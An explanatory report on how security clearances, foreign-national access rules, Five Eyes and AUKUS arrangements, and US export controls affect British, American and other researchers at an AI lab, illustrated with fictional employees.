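A British researcher with a green card may have a right to a review if DCSA decides against them. The Department of Defense directive on reviewing contractors' clearance cases defines an applicant as a US citizen who needs a clearance or an immigrant alien who needs an LAA. The definition does not mention other foreign nationals, so someone on a temporary work visa may not have the same right.

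Once Catrin becomes a US citizen, she can apply for a clearance on the same terms as someone born in America. The company can accept her naturalisation certificate or US passport as proof of citizenship. She could qualify for Top Secret, get temporary access during the investigation and keep her clearance when one programme ended and another began.

If she already had an LAA, her employer would have to tell DCSA about her new citizenship. American agencies generally reuse recent investigations, so they might accept her Tier 5 investigation instead of doing a new one, but the published rules do not specify how this applies to someone moving from an LAA to a clearance.

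Some researchers who seem to need an LAA may already be US citizens. A person born in London to an American parent can be a citizen from birth, and under the rulebook a State Department Consular Report of Birth Abroad counts as proof. A lab should check whether a researcher is a citizen before starting an LAA application.

### Dual nationals

A person with both British and American citizenship can hold a US clearance. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, set the standards. Under Guideline C, on foreign preference, adjudicators ask whether someone has acted as though they prefer another country to the United States. Holding a second citizenship, or using the rights that come with it, does not disqualify anyone unless there is objective evidence of a conflict with American interests or an attempt at concealment.

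The rules were much harsher before June 2017. ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017) explains that an American who exercised any right of citizenship in any other country could be disqualified. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) describes how the Defense Department and many other agencies made people surrender or destroy a foreign passport or lose their clearance. Older advice that a researcher must give up a British passport is therefore out of date.

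Catrin could keep her British citizenship after becoming an American citizen, but she would have to disclose it when officials required her to, and use her American passport when entering or leaving the United States. Failing to do either can raise a security concern. Applying for another country's citizenship can also raise one, though this would matter more to an American researcher who decided to become British. Adjudicators can take into account that a foreign citizenship came from birth or parentage, or that the other country poses little risk to American security.

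Guideline B, on foreign influence, is likely to matter more for Catrin. It covers relationships and interests that another country could use to pressure her, or that might divide her loyalties. Her parents in Wales, a flat in London and a large investment in a British company could all be relevant. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, so British ties should usually be easier to explain than ties to a hostile state. They also consider whether she has deep and longstanding ties to the United States, which a recent immigrant will have had less time to form.

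An applicant can satisfy one guideline and fail the other. In February 2026, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals found nothing disqualifying under Guideline C but ruled that the applicant had not resolved the concerns under Guideline B (Foreman, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*).

If Catrin, now a dual national, left the lab for the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, she would be working for a foreign government, which SEAD 4 lists as a possible sign of foreign preference. American adjudicators could decide that Britain posed little risk, but she should expect to explain the job if an American employer later sponsored her for a clearance.

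## What access can an American researcher get when working in London?

An American researcher can keep a US clearance while working in London if the American company still employs them and they still need classified access. American rules limit where they can read and store classified documents, and they usually can't do either in the company's London office. A researcher who joins the British subsidiary instead loses that access and needs British vetting to work on a British contract. Britain can grant Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV) clearance to foreigners, but newcomers may have too little history in the UK for officials to check.

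Ruth Keller, the fictional American engineer who stayed in the Virginia meeting when Catrin had to leave, holds a Secret clearance. The lab moves her to London in September 2027.

### Staying on the American payroll

A posting abroad does not by itself end a US clearance. If Ruth keeps working on the Pentagon project from London, she still has a reason to hold hers. If she moves to the lab's commercial models, her security officer should end her access, because she no longer needs it.

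The American contractor rulebook lets US citizens posted abroad see classified information for a specified American, NATO or foreign government contract. The US government remains responsible for storing American material overseas. Employees can keep it at an embassy, a military base or another site under US government control, but not at their own company's foreign subsidiary. Ruth might have to go to the American embassy in London to read a report that she used to read at her office in the US. The Pentagon would have to arrange this with the embassy first.

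The British subsidiary can hold only the US information that the United States has released to Britain. British security rules govern who can see that copy, including whether Ruth can. A damaging disclosure of confidential information from another state can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989, as the UK government reminds organisations that handle such material.

### Reporting travel and contacts

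While working in London, Ruth still has to meet the US reporting requirements in Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), which covers everyone with a US clearance. The rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) gave contractors overseen by the Defense Department until August 2022 to start reporting their employees' foreign travel.

Ruth has to report personal trips abroad before she leaves, probably including a weekend in Paris. She must also report close or continuing personal relationships with foreigners, such as a British boyfriend, and any foreigner who shares her home for more than 30 days. She does not have to report ordinary dealings with British colleagues. If she held Top Secret, she would also have to report foreign property and bank accounts, and most people who settle in London open an account there within weeks.

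Ruth won't necessarily lose her clearance over any of this, but she could if she fails to report it. The automated record checks that American agencies run on clearance holders probably pick up less about someone who lives in London, so the government depends more on what she and her security officer report.

### Seeing British secrets with an American clearance

While Ruth works for the American company, Britain can rely on an American assurance instead of vetting her itself. Her visit request goes to the International Visits Control Office, which processes visits by foreign nationals to Ministry of Defence sites and cleared contractor sites in the UK, according to the UK government's *Industry Security Assurance Centre* page.

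British residence rules do not apply, because Britain is not doing the vetting. Ruth could attend a SECRET meeting in her first month in London once her visit was approved.

### When the American clearance lapses

If Ruth resigns from the American company to join its British subsidiary, the American company has to end her access, even though both businesses have the same owner.

American agencies have traditionally let former holders regain access within two years without a full new investigation, as long as their last investigation is recent enough. Suppose Ruth joins the subsidiary in September 2028. If she returned to a cleared job in California in early 2030, her employer could probably have her clearance restored fairly easily. If she returned in 2032, she would probably have to start again, and investigators would ask about her years in London and the people she knew there.

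### Who can sponsor British vetting

At the British subsidiary, Ruth needs a sponsor and a specific role that requires a clearance. Her American clearance does not exempt her from either. UK Security Vetting returns any application without a valid sponsor account. According to UK government guidance from December 2021, a contractor with a facility security clearance or an accreditation for supplying vetted staff already has an account. If the subsidiary has neither, it can ask the contracting department to sponsor her.

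American ownership can complicate the facility clearance. According to the UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities*, officials check who owns the British company and who sits on its board, to make sure that neither a foreign owner nor non-British directors can exert foreign control or influence over it. An American lab may therefore have to change how it governs its subsidiary before the subsidiary can hold SECRET material. The Ministry of Defence clears each site separately (MOD, 2024), so a lab with two London offices may need two approvals.

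An AI lab can bid for some contracts before its site is cleared. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, starts sponsoring a supplier's site clearance once the supplier has won the work, and gives no preference to suppliers whose sites are already cleared.

Ruth also needs to settle her immigration status before anyone starts a vetting application, because the UK government (2024) standard for BPSS requires her employer to check her identity and right to work in the UK first. Once the sponsor opens the application, she has 30 days to submit her form online before the system deletes it.

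If she applies while still in California, she may have to fly to the UK for an interview. UK Security Vetting expects applicants who live overseas to return for one, unless the recruiting department has its own policy on overseas interviews. It now conducts most interviews by video, but its guidance does not explicitly extend this to applicants abroad.

### How long she must have lived in the UK

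Official UK policy sets no fixed residence period for SC or DV, although many job advertisements present five years in the UK for SC and ten for DV as legal requirements. According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), applicants need to have lived in the UK long enough for meaningful checks, which may mean 3 to 10 years depending on the level. The policy does not specify a period for each level, and a lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar". The UK government page on clearance levels, updated in September 2024, gives no residence period for SC or DV.

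Babcock's *Nationality & Security*, a defence company's page for job applicants, lists three years of UK residence for BPSS, five for SC and ten for DV, but notes that UKSV looks at each case individually. Security Cleared Jobs' *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a recruitment site's guide, is stricter about SC. It says applicants must normally have lived in the UK for five continuous years immediately before applying, though they do not usually need British citizenship.

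These figures are useful for planning because they probably reflect what employers see in practice. By these figures, Ruth would look like a normal candidate for SC in September 2032 and for DV in September 2037. An employer that rejects her before then is making its own judgement about her chances. The Welsh Youth Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) shows that one public employer is less strict. It asks applicants whether they have three years' residence, and repeats the official position that a shortfall need not rule them out.

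The one firm five-year rule applies only to non-British employees who need vetting for a NATO contract. People may have mistaken this for a general rule about SC.

British citizens can have the residence problem too. If Catrin spends six years in California and then comes home, officials will have little recent British history to check. She would have an advantage over Ruth because they could still check her earlier life in the UK, and perhaps the records from her previous vetting.

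### Filling the gaps

For BPSS, the employer must verify the past three years of employment and check any periods overseas that add up to six months or more. It may ask a recent arrival for a police certificate from the countries where they lived, which for Ruth would probably mean an FBI record check. SC can also include overseas records where appropriate, according to the Ministry of Defence Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* page for recruits.

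Other parts of Ruth's life are harder to check. Vetting can extend to an applicant's partner, parents and housemates, and the Security Service (MI5) may hold little on a family in Ohio. A British credit agency will have almost nothing on someone who arrived last year. A clean result in these databases is much weaker evidence about Ruth than about Catrin, so officials consider whether the checks can give them enough assurance as well as whether they found anything bad.

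The department that needs the clearance can also limit the risk, for example by reviewing Ruth's clearance after two or three years instead of ten. An employer may appoint someone conditionally while vetting continues, subject to a risk assessment, and Ruth could do unclassified work until it finishes.

Departments currently have less freedom to clear someone against UKSV's recommendation. In April 2026 the Prime Minister commissioned a review of the vetting system, chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford (*Vetting Review Terms of Reference*, 2026), after controversy over Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reported that the government had suspended every department's right to overrule UKSV until the review is complete. Until then, a department that wants Ruth for a contract cannot clear her if UKSV recommends against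 it, even if the only problem is her short time in Britain. A lab should check whether the review has finished and what replaced the old arrangement.

### Whether Britain uses the American investigation

Ruth has already been through an American investigation that covers the years British databases miss, so using it would be the obvious solution. Britain's published vetting policy neither provides for this nor forbids it. Officials must consider "what checks can be carried out and the information available", so they could take an American clearance into account.

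The detailed rules may be in documents the public cannot see. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, refers to a fuller Cabinet Office Personnel Security Policy marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Foreign Office told MPs that it relies on the published controls and on other Cabinet Office policy documents containing sensitive material, according to Beyond the Vote's *Response from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

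British officials might ask the Americans only to confirm that Ruth held a Secret clearance and left in good standing. They would learn far more from the investigation file, which includes interviews and financial records, but asking for it would raise privacy problems. The lab should tell its British sponsor about the clearance early, but should not count on it to shorten the process.

### What Britain keeps for its own nationals

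SC would not give Ruth access to every British document or job. Some documents carry a national caveat such as UK EYES ONLY, which bars foreign nationals, including those living in the UK, from seeing them unless the originator agrees. If the Ministry of Defence gave the subsidiary a UK EYES ONLY report on weaknesses in a British system, only Catrin could read it, even if she and Ruth both held SC.

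If Ruth manages Catrin in a small research team, the caveat may prevent Ruth from reviewing part of Catrin's work. The lab should ask about caveats before it assigns people to a contract, because the clearance level in the contract will not show whether any apply.

Government jobs have separate rules. Under the UK government's *Civil Service Nationality Rules*, only UK nationals can hold "reserved" posts, and some have further nationality or residence conditions. Other posts are generally open to Commonwealth, Irish and certain European citizens but not to Americans, although departments can make exceptions. The intelligence agencies recruit British citizens. These rules do not stop Ruth from working on a government contract as the subsidiary's employee, but they could matter if the client wanted to hire her as a civil servant.

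### American secrets from the British payroll

If the subsidiary wins part of a classified Pentagon contract, Ruth may be harder to place on it than Catrin, even though Ruth is American and has already held a US clearance.

Under UK government guidance from March 2020, a person's own country usually does this kind of vetting, and the host country does it only occasionally. Britain considers foreigners only for NATO contracts, so it could vet Catrin for the Pentagon contract but not Ruth, however long Ruth had lived in London.

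The remaining option may be for British officials to ask the US government whether Ruth is eligible for a clearance. The Dutch–American arrangement allows this, but it is not public whether the UK–US arrangement does too. If the lab expects Ruth to need American secrets, it would be simpler to keep her on the American payroll.

Ruth could not get round this by seeking a clearance before the contract arrives, because Britain refuses speculative requests.

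If Ruth already held SC for a Ministry of Defence contract, she would still need permission to see American material. Under the 2020 guidance, non-British nationals usually need the partner government's written approval before they see its CONFIDENTIAL or SECRET information. The wording also covers people who lack the partner country's nationality, and it is unclear whether the rule exempts Ruth, who is American but not British. Read literally, it requires her to get American approval. She would probably get it more easily than Luc, but her security officer should ask for it and not assume that her passport is enough.

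The 2020 and 2021 guidance appears to be the latest detailed version the government has published. The Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally*, updated in August 2025, introduces the subject but doesn't set out rules. The Cabinet Office's *International classified information* (2014), the older page for clearance forms, shows no update after August 2018 and describes its guidance as for UK nationals. The general vetting policy is still available through the Cabinet Office's *HMG personnel security controls* page, which gives no version number.

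### Researchers from other countries

London offices also employ many people who are neither British nor American. They face the same residence expectations as Ruth for British government contracts, but they have no American clearance to use instead. The table assumes that each person works for the British subsidiary and needs a clearance for a contract.

| Employee | British government contract | NATO contract | American government contract |
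|---|---|---|---|
| British citizen who has always lived in the UK | Britain can vet them | Britain can vet them | Britain can vet them |
| American, two years in the UK | Possible, but officials may lack enough information | Britain will not vet them; the US might give an assurance | Britain will not vet them; the US might give an assurance |
| American, six years in the UK | Britain can vet them | Britain can consider vetting them | Britain will not vet them; the US might give an assurance |
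| French citizen, six years in the UK | Britain can vet them | Britain can consider vetting them | Britain will not vet them; France might give an assurance, and the US would have to agree to release the information |

Luc is in the last row. If his Ministry of Defence project uses American and Australian reports, he needs approval from both governments, and either may refuse. Britain sets no nationality rule for RESTRICTED information, a lower level that some allies use but the United States does not. Officials still have to consider whether the partner would object.

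Luc would avoid most of these requests if he became a British citizen. Ruth could too if she settled in London and became a citizen, and Britain could then also vet her for American contracts. But she would have to consider whether she might want to return to cleared work in the United States, where adjudicators can treat an application for foreign citizenship as a possible concern.

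## Do the Five Eyes and AUKUS arrangements go further?

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) share intelligence closely, but each vets its own people, and there is no single Five Eyes clearance. Australia has published the most generous rule. Its vetting agency can recognise a clearance from any of the other four countries, but only for a specific job and after an official has waived the usual citizenship requirement.

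AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the UK and the US announced in September 2021. It has detailed security rules for submarine secrets. British MPs have pressed for the three countries to recognise each other's clearances for AUKUS work, but none of the three governments appears to have announced such a scheme.

### Where the idea comes from

American officials can mark a document "REL TO USA, FVEY" to show that they have approved its release to all five governments. The marking does not clear anyone to read the document, but it is probably why people believe there is a Five Eyes clearance. No British clearance is enough to read a document marked NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals.

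The agreements behind this sharing are also separate. According to South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, Australia has agreements or arrangements with each of its four partners. Some Australian organisations also have their own arrangements with particular foreign organisations. If Britain confirms Catrin Hale's clearance to Australia, Canada does not have to accept it.

Insiders disagree about whether the AUKUS countries should all handle secret information in the same way. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Calvin Bailey, an MP who had worked in a Five Eyes organisation, argued that they should. Steve Carlier, president of Rolls-Royce Submarines, expected three different systems with agreed statements of equivalence between them. His company already works with the Americans on that basis.

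### The signals-intelligence agreement of 1946

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of an agreement, now usually called UKUSA, that British and American intelligence authorities signed on 5 March 1946. The agreement covered communications intelligence, which comes from intercepting other countries' messages. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the arrangements over the following decade. The British and American governments released the early texts in 2010.

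Both sides agreed to protect this intelligence under identical security regulations, which they would write and review together. Each country's board decided which of its own people could receive the intelligence, but both boards had to agree before anyone passed it to a country outside the arrangement.

The security rules that accompanied the agreement limited access to people who needed the intelligence for their work. Each person first had to go through "indoctrination", a formal briefing on the material and how to protect it. Both countries also had to try to keep people with current knowledge of the work away from assignments where an enemy might capture and question them.

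Modern practice is similar. A compartment is a category of intelligence with its own list of approved readers. Vetting makes someone eligible for access to a compartment, and a briefing then admits them to it. An officer with access to one compartment may know nothing about others.

The 1946 agreement also barred each side from giving the intelligence to a person or organisation that would exploit it commercially, unless it notified the other side and obtained its consent in each case. Under those terms, an AI company would need both governments' permission to train a product on intercepted messages. The current rules are secret, so it is unclear whether this restriction survives in the same form.

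### Staff on exchange between agencies

Intelligence agencies probably come closest to recognising each other's clearances when they exchange staff. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), post some of their staff to each other as "integrees". A British integree at the NSA works under American direction and rules but remains a GCHQ employee.

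Neither agency publishes the full procedure. In outline, GCHQ vets its officer and vouches for her, and the NSA decides which compartments her job requires and briefs her on each. If a compartment contains another organisation's material, that organisation may also have to consent. The officer does not get an American clearance that she could take to another employer.

The arrangement depends on government employment. GCHQ knows the history of the officer it sends to the NSA and can recall or discipline her. It also has a strong reason to choose carefully, because the NSA could share less with Britain if she misused American secrets. A private lab cannot offer the NSA the same reassurance. Its researcher might leave for a competitor, and the lab has no secret intelligence that the NSA would lose access to if relations broke down. Contractors also work inside intelligence agencies, but under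 a government contract.

The submarine programmes exchange government staff too. Vice Admiral Sir Chris Gardner, who runs Britain's Submarine Delivery Agency, told MPs at a hearing in December 2025 that Australians were working in his agency and British staff in the Australian Submarine Agency.

### Australia's rule on Five Eyes clearances

Suppose the lab's Australian subsidiary wins a classified contract from the Australian Department of Defence and wants Catrin in Canberra for two years. She is British and holds SC. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) normally clears only Australian citizens whose backgrounds it can check, but AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen’s Security Clearance* (2025) describes an exception:

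1. Catrin's Australian sponsor creates a profile for her in AGSVA's online system and requests a clearance. The sponsor names the country and agency that issued her British one.
2. The sponsor applies for a citizenship waiver. The application describes her job, explains why the sponsor prefers her to other candidates, and includes a risk assessment and an "exceptional business case".
3. The head of the responsible Australian government body, or a chief security officer with delegated authority, approves the waiver.
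4. If AGSVA accepts the waiver, it asks the British agency to confirm that Catrin's clearance is current, and then updates her Australian record.

The waiver lets AGSVA either vet her itself or recognise and transfer her existing clearance. This is closer to converting a foreign clearance than anything the UK or US publishes. AGSVA still decides whether she is suitable, so the waiver does not guarantee a clearance.

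Australia evidently wants these waivers to remain exceptions. The waiver covers only the job for which the sponsor obtained it, so if Catrin moved to another project, the sponsor would have to review it and submit a new risk assessment. The sponsor must also review it every year, and government bodies must report how many waivers they have in force.

She also could not read documents marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only). The organisation that produced a document could replace the marking or prepare a version without the most sensitive parts, but a waiver alone would not let her see the original.

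AGSVA recognises only a current clearance, so Catrin might have no clearance to transfer if she resigned from the London subsidiary before AGSVA checked with Britain. The lab should probably complete the Australian application before it changes her employer.

Australia has a simpler procedure for shorter postings. It can recognise a foreign clearance for up to 12 months if the holder is travelling there on defence business, their country has an information-security agreement with Australia, and their government's security authority first confirms the clearance. AGSVA's description of this procedure does not mention a citizenship waiver, so it would suit Catrin better if she needed only six months in Canberra.

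Sponsors should check both procedures against the current policy, because AGSVA's fact sheet dates from March 2025 and the Australian Government's *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) announced a new edition of the underlying Protective Security Policy Framework on 1 July 2026. The fact sheet also may not apply to someone who needs Australia's highest clearance, the new Top Secret – Privileged Access. Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, now runs that clearance, while AGSVA keeps the two levels below it, according to Defence Connect's *Australia overhauls top-level security clearances*.

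| Country | Can a citizen of a Five Eyes partner hold its clearance? | How it treats the partner's clearance | What the person still cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, with a waiver for a specific job | Can recognise or transfer it, or recognise it temporarily for a defence visit | AUSTEO documents |
| UK | Yes, if officials can check enough of the person's background | Accepts assurances for visits; publishes no rule on using a foreign clearance in place of British vetting | UK EYES ONLY documents |
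| US | No, but a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) is possible in rare cases | Accepts assurances for visits; treats the certificate as a supporting document in an LAA application | With an LAA: Top Secret, intelligence and anything the US has not released to the person's country |

Australia's rule would not help Catrin in California, but it could help her American colleague, Ruth Keller, if the lab sent Ruth to Canberra instead of London, because AGSVA could ask the American authorities to confirm Ruth's Secret clearance.

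### The nuclear agreement of 1958

Britain and the United States share nuclear secrets under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, which covers nuclear weapons and naval reactors. The agreement does not create a common clearance, even though this is some of the most sensitive information either country has.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* gives the text of the UK-US agreement as amended in July 2024. Neither government may pass the other's information to unauthorised people. Each can specify which categories of people may see the information it supplies and can further limit its distribution. The two governments leave much of the practical detail to separate security arrangements.

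The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) made few changes that affect individual staff. It removed a deadline of 31 December 2024 for transfers of nuclear material and equipment. The amended text also counts British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material as classified information, although British staff don't need SC to access material at that level. The American rules for handling this material are left to a further document.

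Companies can take part, because each government can authorise people to share naval propulsion information directly with people the other government has designated. Carlier told MPs that Rolls-Royce benefits from this "industry-to-industry exchange" with the Americans. Having staff with DV clearance would not be enough for an AI lab to join, since governments decide who participates and restrict use of the information mainly to defence planning.

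### The naval nuclear agreements under AUKUS

AUKUS extended some of this co-operation to Australia, which plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines. The three governments first signed an agreement on sharing naval propulsion information in November 2021. The text appears in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024).

A broader agreement, signed in August 2024, has since replaced the 2021 agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that the new agreement took effect on 17 January 2025 and also permits transfers of reactors and nuclear material. It has an appendix with detailed provisions on personnel security (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The rules below come from the 2021 agreement. The newer rules are probably similar, but a company working on submarines should use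 the 2024 text.

Under the 2021 agreement, people could see naval propulsion information only if their official duties required it and the government providing access had cleared them. Holding a clearance or a senior rank was not enough on its own. In urgent cases, officials could grant a provisional clearance based on the records immediately available, but they had to begin the full clearance process at once.

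Each government judged people by its own criteria, but had to share those criteria with the other two and notify them of significant changes. Security officials could also visit each other to examine how the rules worked in practice, with the aim of making the three systems reasonably comparable. In principle, this lets a government find out whether a partner has lowered its standards before relying on that partner's assurance.

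For visits between Australia and either of the other countries, the visitor's own government had to send a written assurance in advance. It gave the visitor's full name, date and place of birth, citizenship and position, as well as the type of clearance and the scope of the investigation behind it. This requirement did not cover visits between Britain and the United States.

The agreement still restricted access by nationality. Luc, the French researcher in London, could not have seen information from another AUKUS country, even with a British DV. Although Ruth is American, British officials could not have shown her American propulsion information in London without American consent.

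The three governments also had to approve any person or company outside the three defence and energy departments that ran the work before they could take part. A lab hired to build a maintenance model for submarine reactors would therefore have needed approval from all three governments, as well as clearances for its staff, before those staff saw the information.

Carlier told MPs in October 2025 that AUKUS still lacked the direct exchange between companies that the 1958 agreement allowed. Submarine and nuclear technology passed from government to government, and he thought extending the treaty to industry would help.

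### Attempts to align clearances in 2025 and 2026

Submarines are the first "pillar" of AUKUS. The second covers advanced technologies, including AI, cyber capabilities and undersea warfare, and is more relevant to AI labs.

At the same hearing, Harry Holt of the defence company Babcock said the differences between the three clearance systems were "probably an irritant" for now but would become more of a challenge over time. He wanted the governments to establish which clearances were equivalent. Matthew Evans of techUK, a technology trade association, said his organisation was working on the same problem. Carlier did not think the current system was a particular problem for the number of staff his company exchanged, but he expected that to change as the number grew.

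Andrew Kinniburgh of Make UK Defence, another trade association, said the Ministry of Defence had stopped companies from clearing other organisations' staff, so small suppliers now needed the ministry to sponsor them. He called this "a massive bottleneck", because many AUKUS discussions take place at a classified level. An AI start-up with no cleared staff could be shut out of discussions that would help it find a contract, and recognition of clearances between the three countries would not solve this problem.

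In December 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told MPs that he saw no immediate need for a special AUKUS visa. He argued that the immigration system worked for the number of people involved, but said the government would keep the question under review. A visa would only let staff live and work in another country, and they would still need a clearance to see its classified information.

The Defence Committee wanted faster action. *8th Report* (2026), Beyond the Vote's April summary of the committee's findings, reports that the committee asked the government to set out a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work. Recognition would let staff use a clearance in a partner country, while continuity would let them keep their original clearance during their time away. Britain could probably arrange continuity by changing its own rules.

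Mott MacDonald, an engineering company, told the committee that an expert who goes abroad to help an AUKUS partner can lose their clearance and have to apply for it again. The company then pays for the process and cannot make proper use of the expert when they return. Catrin would face the same problem if she moved to Canberra and gave up her British sponsor.

An MP then asked the Cabinet Office what progress it had made on mutual recognition. Dan Jarvis replied on 8 June 2026 but did not report any progress. He said the government was committed to AUKUS and would respond to the committee's recommendation in due course, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026).

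The government formally responded on 9 July, as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026) records. The committee's six-month period ended in late October. A company that hopes to rely on a new arrangement should check that response and ask the Cabinet Office whether anything has changed since.

The partners have moved faster on technology than on people. In February 2026, for example, American and Australian officials exchanged letters confirming that they wanted to make full use of existing export-licence exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026).

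### Companies without a government contract

A lab with no government contract cannot use any of these arrangements to get its researchers cleared or to have another country recognise their clearances.

Australia's rule is open to citizens of all the Five Eyes countries, but the sponsor must show that the person needs access to Australian classified information, and a government official must approve the waiver. The lab could not show that need if it sent Catrin to Australia to work on its own unclassified models.

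A contract under the second pillar of AUKUS would be a more plausible way for an AI lab to join these arrangements, but there may be few such contracts. Evans told MPs in October 2025 that the programme had delivered only two innovation challenges and that its priorities were too broad for companies to know where to invest. If the lab won a contract, Catrin would still need her British clearance, and the other governments would have to be willing to accept it for the project.

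The lab could let only Five Eyes citizens work on its most sensitive models. That would be a company rule based on nationality, which employment law might restrict, and it would not mean that any government had vetted those staff.

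## Does a clearance satisfy export controls on AI models and technology?

A security clearance usually does not satisfy export controls, which govern whether technology, secret or not, may reach another country or its citizens. DCSA tells companies that a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) cannot serve as an export authorisation. Catrin Hale could therefore pass the American investigation in California and still need an export licence for the same work.

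American export law accepts British vetting in some cases, mostly for military technology. Those exceptions did not help in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Deemed exports

Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows Catrin a controlled design, the law treats the engineer's employer as having sent it to Britain.

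Two sets of US export rules can apply. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover "defence articles" (weapons, other military equipment and related technical data). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military applications. A lab's commercial models fall under the EAR. The ITAR become relevant if the lab works on a weapon or receives military data for a defence contract.

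Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the EAR rule that releasing technology to a person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that can send a technology to Britain without a licence can generally show it to Catrin in California without one. If sending it to Britain requires a licence, so does showing it to her, even if she holds Developed Vetting (DV). Her French colleague Luc would apparently count as British under this rule once he had permanent residence in the UK, but his French citizenship would still count for an LAA.

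A green card does not make Catrin eligible for a US clearance. However, the EAR's definition of a "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents, so with a green card she could see controlled technology in California without a deemed export.

Ruth Keller is American, so giving her access to the technology in California is not a deemed export, whether or not she holds a clearance. Taking the technology to London is an ordinary export. Her Secret clearance would not authorise that export or let her show the technology to Luc there.

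AI models make deemed exports harder to predict. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a model's output can count as controlled technology even if the model does not. Suppose Catrin tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. If it answers with controlled technical details, the lab may have exported them to Britain by letting her read the screen. The lab can't always tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR.

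A British clearance would not solve this problem. The lab could use its technology control plan to decide who runs such tests, and log staff prompts and the model's outputs. Most researchers will never need to generate controlled information, so the restrictions don't need to cover the whole office.

If the lab needs an EAR licence for Catrin, it must apply for her individually. The application includes her résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be diverted to someone who should not have it. Her British clearance might reassure them, but the lab must keep her away from the controlled work until they decide. The EAR also have licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries, which could make an application unnecessary for some technology. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, although China is the largest source of foreign-trained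 elite AI researchers.

### Military technology at a British company

Vetting matters more under the ITAR, but mainly for employees of companies outside the United States. The exemptions below could help Catrin while the London subsidiary employs her, but generally not if the American parent hires her in California.

| Route | What it covers | Who can qualify at a British company |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality exemption, ITAR section 126.18(d) | Unclassified defence articles | Foreign employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland |
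| Vetting exemption, ITAR section 126.18(a)–(c) | Unclassified defence articles | Other foreign employees, if they hold a host-government clearance or their employer has screened them |
| Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty | Defence articles for approved UK–US purposes | Staff with at least SC, at an approved site |
| AUKUS exemption, ITAR section 126.7 | Most defence articles that stay within the three AUKUS countries | Staff of authorised companies, with further conditions for classified articles |

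Suppose an American contractor has a licence to send unclassified technical data about a military drone to the lab's London subsidiary. The licence names the subsidiary, but some people on the project are neither British nor American. eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* determines whether the subsidiary needs further American approval to show them the data.

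Luc qualifies through his French citizenship, and his British SC makes no difference. He must be a regular employee and must be in one of the listed countries or the United States when he receives the data. He must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, unless his employer is already party to an approved agreement covering the data. The exemption does not let him receive hardware permanently.

A Brazilian colleague could not use the nationality exemption. Section 126.18 has an alternative for employers whose domestic law prevents them from applying that exemption. This probably includes British employers, because UK discrimination law limits how far they can treat staff differently by nationality. The transfer must take place entirely within the country where the company operates and stay within the scope of the original licence.

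The British company must then have effective procedures to prevent diversion. It can meet this requirement by having the Brazilian employee obtain a security clearance from the British government. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that runs the ITAR, explained in 2011 that any level of clearance would do. DDTC's *Frequently Asked Questions* also confirmed that American exporters do not have to check whether the foreign company has met the conditions, but recommended making sure the company understands them.

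If the employee has no clearance, the company can screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries that the ITAR restrict, such as China and Russia, and have them sign a nondisclosure agreement. These contacts can include regular travel to such a country, a home there, a salary from there or continuing contact with its agents. Nationality alone does not rule anyone out, but substantive contacts in the most restricted countries create a presumption against the employee. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

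### The exchange of notes in 2011

This exemption became available on 15 August 2011. Four days earlier, the US State Department (2011) had sent the British embassy a note accepting that the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), Britain's ordinary pre-employment check, met the ITAR's screening requirement. A British company could therefore rely on a check it already carried out for government contracts, but it would probably still need the nondisclosure agreement that the ITAR list alongside the screening.

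The State Department accepted BPSS for unclassified defence articles, although it is not a clearance. This may be the most generous recognition of British vetting in American export law, because so many people have passed the check.

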